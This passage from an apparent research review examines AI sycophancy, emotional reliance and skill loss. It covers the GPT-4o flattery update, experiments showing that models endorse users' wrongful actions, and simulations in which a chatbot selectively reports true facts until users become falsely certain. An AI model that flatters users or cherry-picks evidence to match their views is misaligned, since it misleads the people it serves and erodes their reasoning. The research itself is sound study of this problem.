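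Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This was true even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed the distortion. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words in ways that conflicted with their values. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

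Such ratings matter because developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and had a standard preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so training with this model would probably not correct the problem on prompts like these.

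Although the sample is large, this method analyzes each conversation separately, so it would miss the shared mistakes of the 101 citizens. Researchers would have to compare conversations to find such mistakes. Clio already groups similar requests, so it could be a starting point.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, dependence or pet names. They stored only the labels, but linked them to internal user identifiers. This let them follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, whereas Sharma and colleagues could examine only isolated conversations.

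Most of the users Phang and colleagues studied treated ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users would hide this group. In their survey of 4,076 users, heavy users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though this was a minority view in both groups.

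*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised trial that accompanied the analysis, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers varied the version of ChatGPT and the instructions for using it, and measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

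People who spent the most time using ChatGPT tended to have worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues report that voice was associated with better well-being after controlling for time spent, while The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* summarises the result as voice making no difference. The trial did not randomise how long people talked, and lonely people may have talked more, so it cannot show that heavy use caused the harm.

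None of the four outcomes measures reasoning. How fond someone is of an assistant doesn't determine whether they check its claims or simply believe them. Trials of skill loss come closer to measuring epistemic dependence.

In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated how many of its users were in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presented the work as part of an update to ChatGPT, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of users had conversations indicating heightened emotional attachment, another 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of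 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, of whom 0.15 per cent would be 1.2 million people and 0.07 per cent would be 560,000.

These numbers are not comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. If each user had ten conversations a week, and each affected user showed the sign in only one of them, 0.15 per cent of users would correspond to 0.015 per cent of conversations.

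### Errors at low rates

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure. Rarity makes even a good classifier unreliable. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations has a severe problem, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
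|---|---|---|
| Severe problem | 900 | 100 |
| No severe problem | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8 per cent. The flags suggest a rate of 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true rate. Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-positive rate)

The corrected estimate here is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But if researchers believe the false-positive rate is 0.9 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, they will get 0.0021, more than twice the true rate.

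The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used must produce far fewer false alarms than this one. It rated only 0.076 per cent of conversations as severe for reality distortion, so false alarms at that level cannot exceed that share of the sample. Still, about 1,140 conversations received the rating, and many of those ratings could be mistakes. To validate the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The classifier gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. That sample was small and chosen to include many severe cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the classifier makes mistakes across thousands of ordinary conversations.

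The scale for users who treat the AI as an authority also wrongly flagged conversations in which the roles were reversed and users made the AI call them "Master". In a test, the small model that screened the sample wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of the moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

Comparisons between topics are more reliable than totals, provided the classifier makes similar mistakes in each topic. Random error is unlikely to explain why the rate was 8 per cent for relationships and under 1 per cent for software. Systematic error could explain part of the gap, though, if emotional language tends to cause false alarms.

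Even a perfect classifier can't determine from chat logs alone whether a conversation had a lasting effect on a user's beliefs. A user may tell the AI "you've opened my eyes" and have second thoughts the next day, or close the window without replying and believe what it said for years. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how far AI's effect on opinions had faded because they contacted the participants again later.

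### Other people's users and other people's data

Claude's users are not a representative sample of society. The Clio results exclude business customers, and Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, most of them by voice. The choice of users seems to affect results considerably. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections that each contain about a million conversations with free or experimental services. They found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a different mix from Claude's.

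Companies also decide which results to publish. Anthropic employees built Clio and led the disempowerment study, and OpenAI employees led the analysis of ChatGPT. Both companies released uncomfortable findings, including Anthropic's evidence that users liked the conversations it was worried about. This suggests that they don't publish only good news, but outsiders cannot tell what else they measured.

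Outsiders can check part of the work. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that other companies could apply them to their own assistants, and OpenAI published its emotion classifiers. Independent researchers can run both on the public collections, but if they found a different rate of reality distortion there, they would not know whether Anthropic's classifier had made mistakes or the users were different.

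A direct check would require someone outside Anthropic to read a sample of the roughly 1,140 conversations that the classifier rated as severe. These are among the conversations that users would least want a stranger to read, because people may describe delusions in them that they have told nobody else about.

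## Sycophancy: from quality defect to societal risk, 2022–2026

Researchers have studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users, since at least 2022. They first treated it as a flaw in the model's answers and only later measured its effects on the people who read them. Sharma and colleagues linked it to distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude.

### Agreement as a wrong answer

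In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had a language model write questions in which invented users described themselves and then asked for an opinion on a political issue. The models tested tended to change their answers to match the user's politics, whether conservative or liberal, and larger models did so more.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), whose first author later led the study of Claude conversations, reported similar tests on AI assistants. When the researchers said they liked or disliked a text, the assistants' comments on it shifted towards that opinion. The assistants also often gave up correct answers when questioned. The researchers also found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views in the human comparisons that developers use for training.

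That last finding suggests how a model could learn to flatter without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw. One reply praises the plan and another points out the flaw. (The numbers are invented.)

1. **Raters choose.** Out of 100 raters, 55 prefer the praise and 45 the criticism. Some enjoy the praise, and others fail to notice the flaw.
2. **A reward model learns their choices.** It gives each reply a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring the praise is 1/(1 + e^−(r_praise − r_criticism)). To predict 55 per cent, it has to score the praise ln(55/45) = 0.20 points higher.
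3. **Training raises the score.** The developer adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. The best result multiplies the original odds of praise by e^(0.20/β).

If the assistant originally praised such plans half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so training turns a slight preference among raters into a habit of praising 88 per cent of the plans. With β = 1, the figure would be only 55 per cent, so the outcome depends on how hard the developer trains. It also depends on the data, since Sharma and colleagues found little such effect with a standard preference model.

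### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about users, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial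 on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.02 points, and training will favour it.

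Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

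OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to release the update despite its testers' unease, and it did so because the numbers were favourable. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the release was a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

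OpenAI wrote both accounts soon after its own failure, and did not report in either how much more sycophantic the update was or how many people it harmed. The accounts do show that user approval is a poor test for sycophancy, since the favorable user ratings OpenAI saw before the launch may have helped cause the problem.

### Advice about other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image. A reply can do this even when it contradicts the user. For example, a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may get the reply "You did what's right for you". A test for agreement would not flag this reply, but it tells the user what they probably hoped to hear.

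To measure it, they asked 11 models personal questions that had no answer to look up. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Material | Items | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
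| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | Not compared | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues describe the first difference as 48 per cent, but they apparently mean percentage points, which gives the 87 per cent in the table. In one example from The Decoder, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

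The percentages exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice produced a reply that counted. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had blamed. Reddit's users may also have unusual standards, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges.

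They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants talked to an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much the supportive AI changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

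| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. Yet participants rated the supportive replies as better and were about 13 per cent more willing to consult the same source again. Participants trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

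The smaller effects in real conversations are probably closer to those in ordinary life, but they are harder to call errors. Nobody had judged who was at fault in those disputes, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

### Political opinions and the choice of comparison

Sycophancy could affect public debate more directly by hardening political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, using four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the topics included gun rights and abortion, and participants stated their views and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot.

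Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they could not easily have corrected for the flattery.

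Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts accounted for its effect on attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A chatbot that stopped complimenting its users but still chose facts to suit them would therefore be less pleasant but might mislead them just as much. For example, the five true statements about road injuries would mislead a resident who already disliked the speed limit.

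Rathje and colleagues could measure the effects of flattery and disagreement separately because they also had a control group, which talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. Cheng and colleagues had no such group, and they instructed their critical AI to treat the user's actions as unjustified. If people who talked to the flattering AI ended up more certain than people who talked to the critical one, that comparison alone can't show whether the flattering AI made people more certain or the critical AI made them less certain.

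In the longest study in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), 1,364 Americans either were given no AI or discussed personal problems 12 times over three weeks with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. All three versions had the same instructions on tone. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides.

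Participants who used the sycophantic AI for three weeks did not become measurably less intellectually humble or rate themselves further above average than those who used the neutral AI. They were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging AI, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

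Some of the effects that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism making people humbler. The null results do not refute Rathje and colleagues' findings on politics, because that study had a control group and covered different topics. Cheng and colleagues did not use a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. If they do, comparing flattery with neutral replies would understate the effect of flattery.

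The three-week study did find changes in how people felt about others. Participants with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral AI, though they spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and their inclination to ask it for advice came closer to their inclination to ask friends and family. These effects are small, but they involve the people most likely to tell someone that a chatbot has misled them.

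### A flatterer and an ideal reasoner

A natural response is that careful people would see through the flattery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, challenge it with a model of a user who never makes a mistake in weighing evidence. She follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. If H is a hypothesis, r is the chatbot's reply and H′ stands for each possible hypothesis in turn, her new belief is:

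P(H | r) = P(r | H) × P(H) / Σ P(r | H′) × P(H′)

Suppose this user is Ruth, the baker on Mill Road, who wants to know whether the new speed limit has made the town's roads safer or more dangerous. She starts by giving each a 50 per cent probability. The roads are in fact safer. In each round, the AI sees two new facts and reports one of them. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the other way.

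Ruth begins by saying that she thinks the roads have become more dangerous. The AI has found that injuries fell across the town and that they doubled on Mill Road. Both facts are true, but it mentions only Mill Road because that supports her. Ruth knows that such a fact would turn up with probability 0.6 if the roads were more dangerous and 0.4 if they were safer, so she calculates:

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

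She now thinks the false hypothesis is 60 per cent likely to be true. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has assumed that the AI chose the fact at random.

The AI's next reply depends on which belief she voices, and she voices a belief more often the more strongly she holds it. When she voices the false belief, the AI supports it unless both facts point to the truth, so she hears a misleading fact with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she voices the true belief, she hears a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. If she is 50 per cent confident in the false belief, her overall chance of hearing a misleading fact is 40 per cent, the same as with an impartial AI. At 80 per cent confidence, the chance is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 54 per cent. Above roughly 71 per cent confidence, each reply is more likely to strengthen her mistake than to weaken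 it.

With these settings and no limit on the conversation's length, Ruth has about a 15 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of the false hypothesis at some point, even though the AI never tells her anything untrue. With an impartial AI, the chance is under 1 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several levels of sycophancy. When the AI could invent facts and always flattered the user, half the simulated users became 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. Restricting the AI to true information reduced the risk, but it was still significantly higher than with an impartial AI, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

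They also simulated a user who knew that the AI might be a flatterer, but not how often it flattered. She did much better, but at some levels of sycophancy she still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial AI. A flatterer that selected true facts misled her more often than one that invented facts, probably because selection was harder for her to detect.

The first user is "ideal" only in the sense that she reasons perfectly from a false assumption about her adviser. The second has better assumptions, and probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the false hypothesis to about 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible. This implies a large danger for people who mistake a flatterer for an impartial source, and a small one for people who understand that it flatters. Chandra and colleagues answer that small risks matter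 at this scale, quoting the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

The simulated users also have no other source of information, whereas Ruth could read the council's figures or ask a neighbour. Unlike real people, though, she has no pride to protect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a similar formal account and tests it on people trying to discover a rule behind some numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds, by a modest 5.4 points on average, but the change varied greatly from person to person.

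### How the classification changed

By 2026, OpenAI and academic researchers had classified sycophancy in several ways. OpenAI, which had treated it as a matter of personality, now considered it a possible reason to stop a launch. Yang and colleagues list it as an unintended harm under persuasion and manipulation. The draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* places it under belief reinforcement and attributes it partly to training models for user satisfaction.

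Lawmakers and courts mostly encountered sycophancy through individual tragedies. At a US Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that developers often design chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling collected by the Human Line Project, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. These counts, from late 2025, do not show how often sycophancy caused the harm, since some users might have become ill anyway.

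Lawsuits need a victim and an injury, so they cover the most severe cases but not a slight increase in certainty among millions of people. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues described sycophancy as a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and proposed that regulators require companies to audit models for it before release.

Anyone conducting such an audit would first have to decide what counts as sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of replies, but this is not comparable with the endorsement rates in the table because the two are based on different definitions. Both sets of figures also come from older models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of their paper that they ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.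 Neither set can be used to judge whether the models of late 2026 flatter people more or less.

### Preference, warmth and the step to society

Many people want an AI that agrees with them, and a developer could reasonably ask why it shouldn't provide one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

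Someone who wants sympathy after a bad day is entitled to it. When people want advice, their preference for flattering chatbots is a weaker defence of sycophancy, because they do not seem to know that they are choosing flattery. Participants in the political experiments thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased, and many in the conflict experiments called the AI that supported them "objective" or "honest". After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several personalities. The choices people made in this study suggest that such a menu would do little to reduce sycophancy.

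An assistant can also be kind without being sycophantic. A doctor can give bad news gently, and a rule against flattery that made assistants cold would deprive people of real comfort. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not change how much a reply affected people's judgement of a conflict, so developers could probably keep the tone and change the content. However, the two may be hard to separate during training. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

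The step from individuals to society is the weakest part of the case. The experiments measured people one at a time, and the effect on a society is not just the sum of the effects on individuals. Imagined opinions among 1,000 voters might be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a sycophantic assistant moved each voter 5 points (an invented figure) further from the middle, the vote would stay at 500 to 500 because nobody would change sides. But the gap between the average supporter and the average opponent would grow from 50 points to almost 60, which could make compromise harder.

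The 101 citizens would also vote as accurately as before, because an adviser that agrees with each of them leaves their mistakes independent. In this respect, a flattering adviser does less damage than a good one that everybody copies. Flattery becomes dangerous when most citizens start out wrong, perhaps because the public evidence is misleading, and need to learn from the few who are right. They may not listen if their assistants have made them more certain and less willing to admit a mistake. To test this, researchers would have to bring people together after they had used such assistants and measure whether the group still corrected its errors.

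## Dependence, lost skills and homogenisation, 2024–2026

A group can correct its errors only if some of its members can still check claims themselves and do not all make the same mistake. Discussions of how AI might weaken this capacity often merge three claims: that people hand mental tasks over to AI (which psychologists call cognitive offloading), that they lose the ability to do those tasks, and that they come to think alike (homogenisation).

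Dependence, lost skills and homogenisation can each occur without the others. A retired accountant who asks an assistant to compare road injuries in her town before and after a new speed limit has handed over the task, but she could still do the sums. A school leaver who never learned to do such sums lacks the skill, but he may still disagree with all his neighbours. Ten statisticians who read the same AI summary may reach the same conclusion without losing any skill.

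These claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. Experiments show that people can do worse without AI shortly after using it, and that stories written with AI's help are more alike. Studies have found only a correlation between heavy AI use and weak critical thinking. The claims that people let AI decide what they believe, and that whole populations get stuck with false beliefs, rest mainly on argument, mathematics and simulation.

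### Working without the AI again

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. One group in each trial had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems alone. A session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

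| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fractions | Fractions | Reading comprehension |
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| People analysed (AI / control) | 185 / 120 | 308 / 277 | 85 / 83 |
| Problems with AI available | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved alone afterwards (AI / control) | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Skipped afterwards (AI / control) | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% | 8% / 1% |
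| Effect on solving, in standard deviations | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Effect on skipping, in standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.42 |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in the first trial. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone removed had solved none of the final problems, the full groups would have averaged about 54 and 55 per cent, leaving essentially no gap.

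The second trial fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar that later disappeared, in case the change of screen was distracting. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

The result is better evidence of missed practice and reduced effort than of lost skill, because people do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group spent that time practising and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the AI group were copying answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do, but they did not test either explanation. They tested people immediately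 afterwards, so the gap might have closed by the next day.

Longer studies also suggest that AI help can hinder learning. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it, though a version designed to guide them did less harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students improved by 30 per cent when they could ask an AI tutor for help at any time, and by 64 per cent when the system decided when to help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* adds that the students with on-demand help practised less.

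### Help that teaches

Using AI can also improve people's skills. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, despite spending less time and typing less. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, and could not edit it, did as well as those who used the tool. The AI seems to have taught by example. Lira and colleagues rightly call their findings an "existence proof", since they show that AI can help people learn but not that it usually does.

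The cancer-diagnosis study *Tool and Trainer?* likewise found that people who had used AI on earlier cases made better judgements without it. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) compared three ways of teaching 270 secondary pupils to reason about climate policy. The pupils who improved most used an AI that asked them questions, pressed them for evidence and would not make the decision for them. But the study assigned whole classes to each group rather than individual pupils, so differences between classes or teachers could explain some of the gain.

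Whether AI help builds a skill seems to depend on which part of the work it leaves to the person. A finished letter shows a learner what to aim for, and they still have to write the next one themselves, but a learner who copies the answer to a fraction problem skips the step worth practising.

### What surveys can and cannot settle

Most people use AI for months or years, far longer than any of these trials lasted, which makes surveys of ordinary users appealing. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to show weaker critical thinking. He proposed cognitive offloading as the link. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), he combined self-ratings with performance tests and interviewed 50 participants.

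His figures fit several explanations. Suppose that AI use and offloading have a correlation of 0.7, and offloading and critical thinking a correlation of −0.7 (the numbers are invented). If AI use causes offloading and offloading weakens critical thinking, a simple linear model predicts a correlation between AI use and critical thinking of 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49. The model predicts the same correlation if weak critical thinkers offload more and therefore turn to AI, or if a general habit of offloading causes both AI use and weak critical thinking. Including offloading in the analysis adds detail but does not show the direction of causation.

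The second fractions trial happens to show how far a survey could mislead. Afterwards, the AI group reported how they had used the assistant:

| Reported use | Share of AI group | Problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |

A survey comparing people who sought answers from the AI with people who did not use it would show a gap of 24 points. In the randomised comparison, having the AI caused an average loss of 6 points. Even if that loss fell entirely on the 61 per cent who sought answers, they would have lost only about 10 points on average. The rest of the gap presumably reflects differences between the people who chose to use the AI in different ways, although three easy fraction problems at the start had shown no significant difference between these groups.

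*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles that varied the cost of asking an AI for help. Lowering the cost led people to ask more often. People who asked for help also did worse once it was gone, but this difference is only correlational, because they had chosen to ask and may already have been struggling. Whatever the cause, people's results with AI gave too high an estimate of how they would do without it, so an employer who judged staff only on AI-assisted work could miss a decline in their skills.

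Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collecting 936 examples of AI use at work. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reports that workers with more confidence in AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves tended to think more critically. These are workers' own accounts of their effort, so they are evidence about offloading rather than ability. Someone who stops checking a reliable tool may be using their time sensibly, but they may not notice if it becomes unreliable.

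### Handing over a belief

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief, intentionally or not. Deciding what to think about a speed limit is a different kind of task from solving a fraction. The paper sets three conditions for belief offloading, which the example of Ruth, the baker on Mill Road, can illustrate.

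1. **Uptake.** The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced. Ruth concludes that the roads have become more dangerous because of the five facts her assistant selected.
2. **Formation.** The person reasons from the belief or acts on it. Ruth votes against the speed limit.
3. **Integration.** The belief persists and guides the person in new situations. A year later, Ruth opposes a similar limit near the school.

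Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person asks for research but keeps the final judgement, as Ruth would if she asked for the arguments on both sides and then made up her own mind. They also contrast it with the "Google effect", in which people do not bother to remember a fact because they expect to find it online again. People can look up a forgotten fact, but a belief affects what they do next and which other beliefs they find plausible.

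The definition has two problems. Guingrich and colleagues first present all three conditions as necessary, then say that the first two may be enough and that the third marks when the belief becomes stable. The conditions also do not require the belief to be false or badly supported. A walker who learns from an AI that a bridge has closed, takes another route and avoids the bridge for a year would meet all three conditions without having acted unwisely.

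The paper by Guingrich and colleagues is conceptual, but researchers could test its conditions by randomly varying an assistant's answer and following its users. The persuasion experiments come close to such a test. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with skilled human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when participants were asked again, typically after ten months, so most of those shifts would probably fail the third condition. Those participants had only one conversation, though, and Guingrich and colleagues are mainly concerned with repeated use. They add that most people rely on a few assistants, so a change to one model could move many people's beliefs in the same direction.

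### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known experiment on homogenisation tested fiction writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

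Access to five ideas raised stories' novelty ratings by 8.1 per cent and their usefulness ratings, which roughly measured how publishable a story was, by 9.0 per cent. The gains went mainly to less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified beforehand by asking every writer for ten words as different from each other as possible. With five ideas, these writers' stories scored about as well as those of the most creative writers, who gained little.

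Doshi and Hauser measured sameness by turning each story into an embedding and calculating its cosine similarity to the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. With scores multiplied by 100, one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the rest by 0.87 points and five ideas raised it by 0.72, each roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories people wrote alone. Writers in both AI groups stayed close to the ideas they had received.

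Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by asking the AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories. The trial tested only one model and one very short form. It does not show that the writers' own imaginations changed, since nobody asked them to write a second story alone.

Using different models would help less if the models gave similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

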